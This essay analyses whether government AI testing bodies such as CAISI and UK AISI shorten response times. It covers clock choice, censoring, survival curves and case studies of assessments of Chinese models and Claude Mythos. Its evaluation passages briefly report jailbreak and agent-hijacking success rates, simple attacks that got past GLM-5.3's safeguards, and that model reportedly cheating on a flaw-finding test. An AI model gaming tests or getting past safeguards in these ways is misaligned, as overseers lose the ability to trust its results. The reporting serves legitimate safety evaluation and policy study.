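# Measuring whether existing AI governance capacity shortens response times

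## What a response time is and what would show that an institution shortened it

Several governments run small public bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models and tell officials what the models can do. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These bodies employ technical staff, maintain sets of tests and have agreements with developers, some of which grant pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its release). A government's standing capacity is the staff, tools, agreements and authority it has in place before an event that calls for them.

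The case for funding standing capacity is largely that it saves time. A government that already has testers can learn in days what would take another government months, because the other would first have to hire people and negotiate access. Supporters add that the money is well spent even if the danger never comes, much as a town keeps a fire station in a year without fires.

### The claim under test

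Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy research organisation, made an early statement of the claim in testimony to a House Science Committee subcommittee on 8 April 2025 (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, 2025). The hearing concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released two open-weight models, V3 and R1, in December 2024 and January 2025, whose trained parameters anyone could download and run. Fist pointed out that DeepSeek had published its research and that its reliance on American chips was publicly known, yet its impact "caught Washington off guard". The first official reaction therefore relied on DeepSeek's own analysis of its models. Fist asked for a dedicated team, which he suggested placing at NIST, to predict the capabilities of unreleased models and forecast what they meant for national security.

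Some people who had not called for such a team were surprised too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same hearing that he was stunned at how fast China had caught up. He admitted that ten months earlier he had called America lucky not to face such a rival yet (Hendrix and Lennett 2025, in *Transcript*). But this surprise is weak evidence that the team would help, because Washington already had some standing capacity when R1 came out and was still caught off guard. The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, existed inside NIST, and Fist named it as a possible place for the new team. That existing capacity may have been of the wrong kind, as Fist's list of missing skills implies, or standing capacity may help less than its supporters suppose.

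Later writers extended the claim to doubters. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) assumes that building the capacity to govern very powerful AI will take years, so a government cannot wait until such AI exists. A preview copy of the essay concludes that optimists and pessimists should agree on building the capacity, whatever they would later do with it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that change would be gradual, as it was with electricity. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps endorsed technical expertise inside government for tracking AI and reacting to new developments. None of them estimated how much time it would save.

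The argument for a doubter fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous capability appears in a given period, and *h* the harm that each day of delay causes. Let *T₀* be the response time without the institution, *T₁* the response time with it, and *c* the institution's cost over the period. The institution pays for itself when

*p* × *h* × (*T₀* − *T₁*) > *c*

A doubter sets *p* low, but the inequality can still hold because *c* is small by government standards. CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The inequality cannot hold if *p* is zero, and Bullock (2026) does not try to persuade readers who are certain that advanced AI is hype. He also concedes a drawback that the right-hand side leaves out, which is that a libertarian would expect an agency with the power to regulate to soon find reasons to use it, even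 if it promises to hold off. If *T₀* equals *T₁*, the institution saves no time, and this part of the case for it fails however high the estimate of the danger.

### Four intervals and a choice of clock

A response time is the time from a starting event, called the clock start, to a response, and both must be specified for the measurement to have meaning. It has four intervals. Detection lasts until the institution notices the event, and assessment lasts until it has found out what the event means. The decision interval ends when someone with authority chooses what to do, and the action interval ends when they have done it.

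Take an invented case. A developer begins to use a new model inside the company on 1 March, announces it on 2 April and releases it to the public on 16 April. A government testing body notices the announcement on 3 April. On 24 April it reports that the model can find serious flaws in hospital software. The health minister orders emergency repairs on 8 May, and hospitals finish them on 22 May. The response time, in days, is any of these:

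| Clock start | To the report (24 April) | To the decision (8 May) | To the end of repairs (22 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use, 1 March | 54 | 68 | 82 |
| Announcement, 2 April | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Public release, 16 April | 8 | 22 | 36 |

On the same facts, the government's response took 8 days or 82, depending on when the clock starts and stops. Detection took 33 days from the model's first internal use, one day from its announcement, and minus 13 days from its public release, because testers had noticed the model before the public could use it. Assessment then took 21 days, the decision 14 and the action 14, whichever starting point is used.

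When the clock should start depends on the danger. If outsiders might misuse the model, exposure begins at release. If the model might be stolen, or might do damage while the developer's own staff are running it, exposure begins with internal use, a date that outsiders seldom know. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models, and the release of any of them could start the clock.

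The intervals also do not always run in order. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, noted at the April 2025 hearing that NASA and the US Navy had already banned DeepSeek from official devices over data privacy. CAISI published its tests more than five months after the hearing. Anyone who timed only the bans would find a quick government response that CAISI's published tests cannot have caused.

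### What would have happened anyway

In the inequality above, *T₁* can be observed once someone has defined when the clock starts and what counts as the response. *T₀* can never be observed, because it depends on what would have happened, and how fast, if the institution had not existed.

Without the testing body, others would usually still be looking for problems and reporting them. Developers test their own models, and so do security companies, academics and the agencies of allied governments. Suppose that in the invented case a security company would have published the same finding on 30 April, and the minister would have read about it in a newspaper and ordered repairs on 12 May. The testing body then brought the finding forward by six days and the decision by four. Its response time of 22 days from the announcement is accurate but is almost no guide to how much time it saved. A slow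 institution whose work nobody else could do may save more time than a fast one that duplicates the work of a competent private firm.

### Five ways a falling response time can mislead

If a testing body's average time from a model's release to its report falls from 50 days one year to 30 the next, several things other than a better institution could be the cause.

Response times may shorten because the events have become easier. Rerunning last year's tests on a modest update of last year's model takes less time than designing and running new ones. But as models learn to carry out longer tasks, a thorough assessment takes longer, so an institution that is improving can look as if it is getting worse.

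The recorded response time may also have fallen because the clock started later, as it did in England's ambulance service. For 97% of calls, the clock used to start no more than 60 seconds after the call connected. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from the national medical director to the Health Secretary, proposed allowing up to 240 seconds for all but the most urgent calls, so that staff could work out which vehicle the patient needed. If staff took four minutes to understand a call, the recorded response time would fall by three minutes even if the ambulance arrived at the same moment. The change had good medical reasons and the letter set out both rules in full, but the old and new figures still cannot be compared in one trend. An AI testing body that started the clock at public release instead of at the announcement would also shorten its recorded response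 time, and in the invented case the reduction is 14 days.

A response time may have fallen because the response narrowed. Under the old ambulance rules, the first vehicle to arrive stopped the clock. For a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment, that vehicle could not transport them, often because it was a motorbike. The letter describes this as "hitting the target and missing the point". Half of all calls had no national target, and in some areas response times for those calls had doubled in two years. A testing body can also narrow its response without intending to deceive anyone. If it used to test AI models for both cyberattack skill and knowledge useful in making biological weapons, and it drops the second test, its reports will come out sooner.

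The average may leave out events that never received a response. When data collection ends, some events are still waiting, so their delays are known only to be longer than the time they have waited so far. Statisticians call this censoring. Suppose that in the first year the body handled five models, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 days, for an average of 50 days. In the second year it finished three of five, in 20, 30 and 40 days, and the other two had already waited 120 and 150 days when the figures were compiled. The average for the three finished models is 30 days. If the two unfinished ones are counted at the time they had already waited, the average is at least 72 days, so the body has become slower.

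Epidemiologists, who time the delays between infection, symptoms and onward transmission, face this problem constantly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* follows earlier work by the same researchers, which found that studies rarely handled the problem correctly and that the resulting errors were large enough to matter to people using the estimates. The paper also warns about right truncation, in which an event enters the data only once its delay is over, so the slowest recent cases are missing. A list of AI evaluations compiled from published reports has this defect. It gets worse if publication stops, as it did for CAISI in June 2026 according to Transformer, because outsiders can no longer distinguish a model that nobody tested from one that officials tested in private.

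Finally, a testing body may get private access to a model before the public clock starts at release. If the testing body in the invented case had received the model on 20 March, it could have published its report on release day, with a response time of zero. UK AISI seems to work in a similar way. Transformer notes that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about their recent models list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, which suggests testing before release. Such access is a gain, and the agreements that secure it count as standing capacity. But a clock that starts at release records zero whether the test took three days or three months, so it cannot show whether the institution is getting quicker. The gain also depends on the developer, who may be free to withdraw the access next time.

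### Comparisons that could stand in for the counterfactual

Nobody can observe *T₀*, so an evaluator has to estimate it, most simply from past response times. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the guidance that British departments follow when they evaluate policies, describes a method called interrupted time series, in which analysts extend the trend from before an institution began work and check whether later results depart from it. The method assumes that the old trend would otherwise have continued, and it works poorly when the change has no clear date. It is hard to apply to AI because few people were recording response times before the testing bodies existed, and an office that hires its staff over two years has no single start date.

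A comparison group weakens the assumption that nothing else shortened response times. Suppose that a country with a new testing body cuts its response time from 60 days to 30, while a similar country without one goes from 60 to 45. The second country's 15-day improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better tests that anyone could download, so only 15 days of the first country's improvement can be credited to the body. This is the difference-in-differences method. Turner (2017), of the University of Sheffield, reported a study of this type on the ambulance trial, comparing changes in trend at the trial sites with those at control sites. Giving call handlers more time, up to 180 seconds in the first phase, did not lengthen response times. A control group does not correct for a change in how response time is defined. If trial sites start the clock later than control sites, the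 difference between them combines any gain from faster ambulances with the effect of the later start, unless analysts time both from the moment the call connects.

Using this method to compare countries raises further problems. Governments that set up testing bodies were probably already watching AI closely, and might have responded faster than others even without them. When a developer publishes what UK AISI found, officials in a country with no institute can read it the same day. The comparison country then also benefits from UK AISI's work, which makes the institute's effect look smaller than it is. There are also few countries and few events to compare, and small samples can both hide real effects and suggest false ones, according to the UK Government guidance.

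Drills avoid several of these problems. An organiser invents an event, presents it to the people who would have to respond and times them. The organiser knows when the clock started, can keep the difficulty constant from year to year, and sees every event that received no response. Participants in a no-notice drill don't know when it will happen, so they can't clear their diaries for it. A drill can also be run with and without the testing body, which is the closest one can get to observing *T₀* directly. However, drills poorly reproduce how ministers and companies behave when money and reputations are at stake, and that behaviour can account for most of the decision interval.

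### A faster report, a faster decision and less harm

A testing body controls how long its own assessment takes, but little else about the response time. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the evaluation had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a contest among advisers close to the president. The assessment and the decision were both quick, so someone looking only at the dates would credit CAISI with a response that others had driven.

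The step from a decision to its effect on harm is longer still. NHS England recognised this when it added measures of treatment to its measures of ambulance arrival. For strokes, it measures the share of patients who receive a scan or clot-dissolving treatment within 180 minutes of the emergency call. An equivalent for AI would measure how long it takes to repair vulnerable systems, which few governments can do centrally.

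Some days saved matter more than others, although the constant *h* in the inequality gives them all the same value. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. Fist doubted that checks before release could stop dangerous capabilities from spreading when other developers would soon publish the same ones, so he proposed using the warning to strengthen defences instead. In the invented case, hospitals finish their repairs 36 days after public release. If attackers need 60 days to turn the model against hospital software, the hospitals are safe, and would have been even if the minister had taken another fortnight. If attackers need ten days, a testing body that brings the repairs forward from day 50 to day 36 shortens the response by two weeks but still leaves every hospital exposed when the attack comes.

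## CAISI's public tests of Chinese models, September 2025 to July 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five assessments of AI models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Outsiders can date both the models' releases and CAISI's assessments at least to the month, which is rare in AI governance. The delay between release and assessment appears to have fallen from about 250 days to seven.

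### Release dates and posting dates

The clock below starts at a model's first public release and stops when CAISI posted its findings.

| Model | Developer | First public release | Findings posted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 250 |
| R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 |
| V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 40 |
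| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

The first three rows come from a single assessment, so most of the apparent improvement depends on which of its DeepSeek models the series starts with. R1 is a poor choice because it had already been public for six months when America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy of July 2025, directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST described the assessment as a response to that plan. If the series starts with V3.1, the newest of the three, the delays are about 40, 36, at most 30, 31 and 7 days, a modest decline followed by one very short delay.

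Posting dates also overstate how long the testing took. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so the tests were over by day 24. The published findings also compared the model's downloads a month after release with those of earlier models at the same age, and the one-month count was not available until 6 December. CAISI (2026) reported that staff completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, 22 days after release, and that the agency posted it on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it on the day it was posted. Transformer had reported a halt to CAISI's publications in June, but the dates alone do not show that the halt caused the nine-day wait. A hospital deciding whether to install GLM-5.2 had to wait 31 days for findings that an official with access to the draft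 could have read by day 22.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in two stages. It first offered the model as a service that it ran itself, and promised to publish the weights (the trained parameters) by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The assessment was early if response time is measured from the release of the weights, which is when attackers can download the model and strip out its refusals.

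CAISI did not keep up that pace. Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). That was 34 days after the announcement, or about 20 days after the weights were released if Z.ai kept to its schedule.

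### What each assessment covered

The delays of seven and 31 days can't be compared because the work was not similar. CAISI mostly uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score.

| Assessment | Capability benchmarks | Safeguards and agent security | Censorship | Also covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, three models | 13 | Yes | Yes | Cost, downloads |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8: cyber, software, science, mathematics | No | Yes, in four languages | Downloads |
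| V4 Pro | 9: the same four domains and abstract reasoning | No | No | Cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 9: cyber, software, science, mathematics | Yes | No | Company background |
| Kimi K3 | 2: cyber only | Only whether the model refused cyber tasks | No | None |

The DeepSeek assessment was the broadest, with 19 benchmarks. Besides skill, NIST measured agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. NIST also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

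CAISI dropped both security tests for Kimi K2 Thinking but kept the censorship test, which measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. The V4 Pro assessment had no security or censorship tests.

CAISI resumed security testing with GLM-5.2 and went beyond benchmark scores. It tried 31 public hijacking attacks, then ran an automated system that kept inventing new ones for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when asked, step by step, to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Z.ai, the model's developer, had reported no results of its own on cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

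Kimi K3's assessment was narrow by design and was titled preliminary. The institutes said that the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and run that model on its own servers, but it could not do the same with Kimi K3 until Moonshot published the weights. The main benchmark was ExploitBench, in which a model receives a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and builds the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than any other model's.

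A second test supported the result. It used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

A change in scope could therefore explain most of the fall from 31 days to seven. The institutes had good reason to put cyber risks first, because the coming release of the weights would make them the hardest to contain. But CAISI gave a single completion date for the whole GLM-5.2 assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether its cyber results were also ready within a week.

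### Reusable tests and a common scale

If standing capacity does save time, it most likely does so by avoiding repeated work. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment had already appeared in its V4 Pro assessment ten weeks earlier. Both documents list scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro on those eight, and all 16 scores in the second match the first after rounding. CAISI almost certainly reused the old results and had to run only the new models.

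CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, and used an existing Inspect version of a science benchmark. The UK's existing capacity thus shortened CAISI's work.

Old scores are useful only if they can be set beside new ones, and benchmarks go out of date. CAISI dealt with this through item response theory, a method from psychological testing that places students who sat different exams on one scale. CAISI (2026) treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

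*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δⱼ* − *θᵢ*))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, which for the V4 Pro assessment covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then converted ability into points, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

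The method can save time in two ways. First, a new model doesn't have to attempt every task, because its results on some tasks of known difficulty give an estimate of its ability, which is used to predict its results on the rest. CAISI ran V4 Pro on part of a set of 285 hacking challenges and inferred a score of 32% for the whole set. Second, CAISI can retire a benchmark and still compare new models with older ones, because enough models have taken both the old and new tests to place the results on one scale.

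The drawback is that the method assumes a single number describes ability within a domain. If browser attacks were the only cyber test, a model that is unusually good at them would look stronger at cyber work in general than it is, which is the risk with Kimi K3. Scores also differ between assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment reported an ExploitBench score of 21.4% for that model, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the Kimi K3 assessment, posted six days later, reported 24%. The difference is smaller than Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, but large enough to matter in a closer comparison.

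It is unclear how many days all this saves. The GLM-5.2 assessment reused nearly all its capability tests and still took at least as long as the V4 Pro assessment, probably because of the added security work. The time it takes to start from nothing is clearer. CAISI, which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, announced a partnership with the data company Scale AI in February 2025. The partnership's first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions, came out in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partners may have spent much of those 20 months on other things. Even so, a government that began writing such a test when a dangerous model appeared would not finish within the delays in the first table.

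### Models that received no public assessment

The delays so far cover only the models that CAISI chose to write about. On 17 June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* ranked the best open-weight models on the company's index of general ability. GLM-5.2 led with 51 points. MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, and V4 Pro each had 44, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 43, and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.1, had 40. By the end of July, CAISI had published no assessment of MiniMax-M3, Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.1, though each had been public for at least 44 days.

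Statisticians handle censored cases such as these with a survival curve, which plots the share of subjects for whom an event has not yet happened against the time since each one's clock started. The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually death. Here the event is a public assessment. At each time *t* when an assessment appears, the curve is multiplied by

1 − *d* / *n*

where *d* is the number of models assessed at *t* and *n* is the number that were still waiting just before it. A model whose observation ends without an assessment counts in *n* up to that day and then drops out.

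Take the five models assessed from V3.1 onwards, and add the three without an assessment.

| Days since release | Assessment posted | Share of the eight still without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100% |
| 7 | Kimi K3 | 88% |
| 30 at the latest | V4 Pro | 75% |
| 31 | GLM-5.2 | 63% |
| 36 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 50% |
| about 40 | V3.1 | 38% |
| 44 | None | 38% |

The median delay for the five assessed models is 31 days, whichever day in April DeepSeek released V4 Pro. Including the three unassessed models raises it to 36 days, when the curve first reaches 50%. This result is fragile, since adding one or two more unassessed models would move the median to about 40 days. Adding three would leave no median, because more than half the models would still be waiting when the curve goes flat.

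So the answer depends on which models count as notable. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, found 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that the firm could match to a specific model, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. Most of the 857 were surely too weak to merit a government's attention. For its response times to be credible, an agency would have to state in advance which releases it meant to assess, such as every open-weight model within a certain distance of the leader on a public index.

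A survival curve also treats an unassessed model as still in the queue, which may be wrong. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI is unlikely to go back to the older model. It is more informative to report that CAISI assessed five of the eight models and that the median wait for those five was 31 days.

CAISI may also have tested some models without publishing the results. On 5 May 2026, when CAISI had published three assessments of Chinese models, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. CAISI has published few of these evaluations, and most probably concerned American models, since the agreements are with American companies. The published tests of Chinese models are therefore a small and unusually visible part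 of the agency's work. Officials may have learned about a model well before the public did, in which case measuring response times by publication dates would make the government look slower than it was.

### How fast private evaluators were

Private evaluators offer the nearest available evidence of *T₀*, the response time without the institution. They scored general ability much faster than CAISI did. Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.2 the day after Z.ai published the weights, and SemiAnalysis dated its score for GLM-5.3 to 18 August, four days after the announcement. CAISI took 31 and 34 days. CAISI therefore saved no time for readers who wanted only a rough ranking of the models.

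Outside groups sometimes tested models' cyber capability before CAISI published its own results. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had tested GLM-5.2 by 30 June. CAISI posted its findings on the model more than two weeks later. Semgrep measured how well models find one common kind of flaw, in which a website lets users open records that are not theirs. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of the 59 hacking challenges Graphistry gave it. These results help a company choose a tool, but they do not measure whether the model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

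CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 sooner than private evaluators did. Its assessment came 34 days after the model's announcement, while Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published theirs after 46. They found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Irregular, a security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multistage attack scenarios and called the result its strongest for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that result on 30 October, 77 days after the announcement. By this measure, CAISI's work brought the finding forward by 12 days, or by 43 for readers who discount Anthropic's verdict on a competitor's product. But Z.ai had warned about the model's hacking ability on the first day,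 so CAISI was confirming and measuring a danger that was already public.

CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro did not cover the model's safeguards. Ten days later, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported a private adversarial test of them.

CAISI's clearest advantage was its access to American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, which it used in the GLM-5.2 assessment so that refusals would not lower their scores. Outsiders who test the public versions may underestimate the American models and conclude that China is closer behind than it is. In late June, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). He concluded that the United States could not risk slowing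 its companies down. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

That correction arrived about three weeks after Sacks spoke. The US government had already lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June. Officials may have seen unpublished results, but the published ones came too late to affect the public argument about how far ahead American companies were. Posting them on 8 July instead of 17 July would still have been too late.

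### The objection to the V4 Pro result

A quick assessment is of little use if it is wrong, and CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro contradicted the developer's. DeepSeek reported results about level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed the model level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI has an obvious interest in that answer because it is part of the Commerce Department. When the earlier DeepSeek assessment came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", so it is fair to ask whether CAISI chose tests on which the Chinese model would do badly.

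The scores partly support the suspicion. On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro came within five points of Opus 4.6 or beat it. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, which tested hacking, abstract reasoning, and rewriting programs in another programming language (PortBench). CAISI weighted its five domains equally. The hacking test was the only cyber benchmark it ran on V4 Pro, and the reasoning test was the only one in its domain, so each counted for about a fifth of the result. PortBench counted for half of the software engineering domain, so the three tests together made up about half of the model's score. CAISI had built two of the three itself and had inferred the hacking score from a subset of tasks.

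CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and had not selected any based on results. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark to check that it was running the model correctly, and gave every model the same token budgets and supporting software. It also published results that favoured DeepSeek, reporting that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

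The best defence is that questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. PortBench is not public, and few outsiders have seen the reasoning tasks. If the public scores were inflated, CAISI should therefore expect a model to do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar ones. Irregular later found signs of this problem in GLM-5.3 when it asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source code. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined.

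But V4 Pro might be worse at these kinds of task, and the scores do not show which explanation is right. A promise about benchmarks also does not cover how the tests are weighted, which models are assessed, or when the results are published. CAISI could have removed some of the doubt by publishing its list of tests and weights before DeepSeek released the model. The set of tests later changed when the GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning and added ExploitBench.

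Other evaluators found a similar gap, at least in cyber capability. UK AISI, using its own tasks, found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. Like CAISI, it found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks. The two institutes share tools and have tested a model together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent evaluators would be. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave an outside estimate for the next model, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with closed models on Epoch's own cyber index.

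## Claude Mythos Preview in Britain and in the European Union

CAISI's tests of Chinese models show how one agency's speed varied between models, while Claude Mythos Preview allows a comparison between governments. The American developer Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Britain had UK AISI. The European Union (EU) had an AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, and a cybersecurity agency called ENISA, but neither had tested the model when Anthropic announced it. They could not buy access either. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale because the model's capabilities had grown so much, and gave it to selected partners for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

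### Britain's first eight days

UK AISI published its test results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Two days later ministers sent an open letter to business leaders. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) wrote that few governments had moved so fast in response to a frontier AI development. Farrell, who works on EU policy at the think tank Pour Demain, attributed the speed partly to unusual staffing rules. UK AISI can offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary, and a simplified approval process speeds up its hiring.

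UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, the range on which the British and American institutes later tested Kimi K3. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

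Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial controls. Neither range had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

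Most of the material for this assessment existed before April. UK AISI had tracked cyber capability since 2023, had built both ranges, and had scores on The Last Ones for eight earlier models, starting with GPT-4o. It needed those scores to report that Mythos was a large advance on its predecessors, not just that it finished the attack.

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its newest range, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). A government that started work on a similar range on 7 April would have finished in early September. The Last Ones is simpler and probably took less time to build, so having it ready probably saved less than five months.

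Tests also become too easy as models improve. UK AISI expected its new cyber range, Zero Energy, to stay difficult for some time, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range was still useful for comparing models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that OpenAI's safeguards were off, that no human defenders took part and that a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. Even so, a testing body has to keep building new ranges to stay ready, and each may be useful for only a few months.

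### Counting from the start of access

The six days run from Anthropic's public announcement, but UK AISI probably had the model before then. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls the work pre-deployment testing. The date UK AISI's access began is not public, though ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* puts it at the April launch. The earliest it could have begun is 24 February, when Anthropic's own staff started using an early version. If UK AISI received the model that day, it took 48 days to publish and the ministers' letter came after 50. If access began on 7 April, the figures are six and eight. The time from access to results could therefore be up to eight times the six days that Farrell praised.

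Officials may also have known the results before the public did. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI had tested Mythos and had already acted on its findings, but gave no details. In December, UK AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model's release, but the prime minister had already seen them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* (2026).

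The first Mythos results soon needed revising. Anthropic gave UK AISI a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By then Mythos could also solve the six longest tasks in UK AISI's set of shorter cyber tests every time, so those tests could no longer measure how much better it was than its rivals. A response time measured only up to the first publication leaves out these corrections.

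### Five months in the European Union

The week UK AISI published its results, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under a voluntary code of practice, but the Commission would not say whether the office had access to the model.

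| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | The AI Office's director tells the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic have not brought access | 29 |
| 11 May | Politico reports that OpenAI has offered the Commission access to a new model with cyber skills | 34 |
| 29 May | Commission officials meet Anthropic in San Francisco, and an offer to ENISA follows within days | 52 |
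| 30 June | The US government lifts an order that had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models | 84 |
| 2 August | The Commission gains powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most capable models | 117 |
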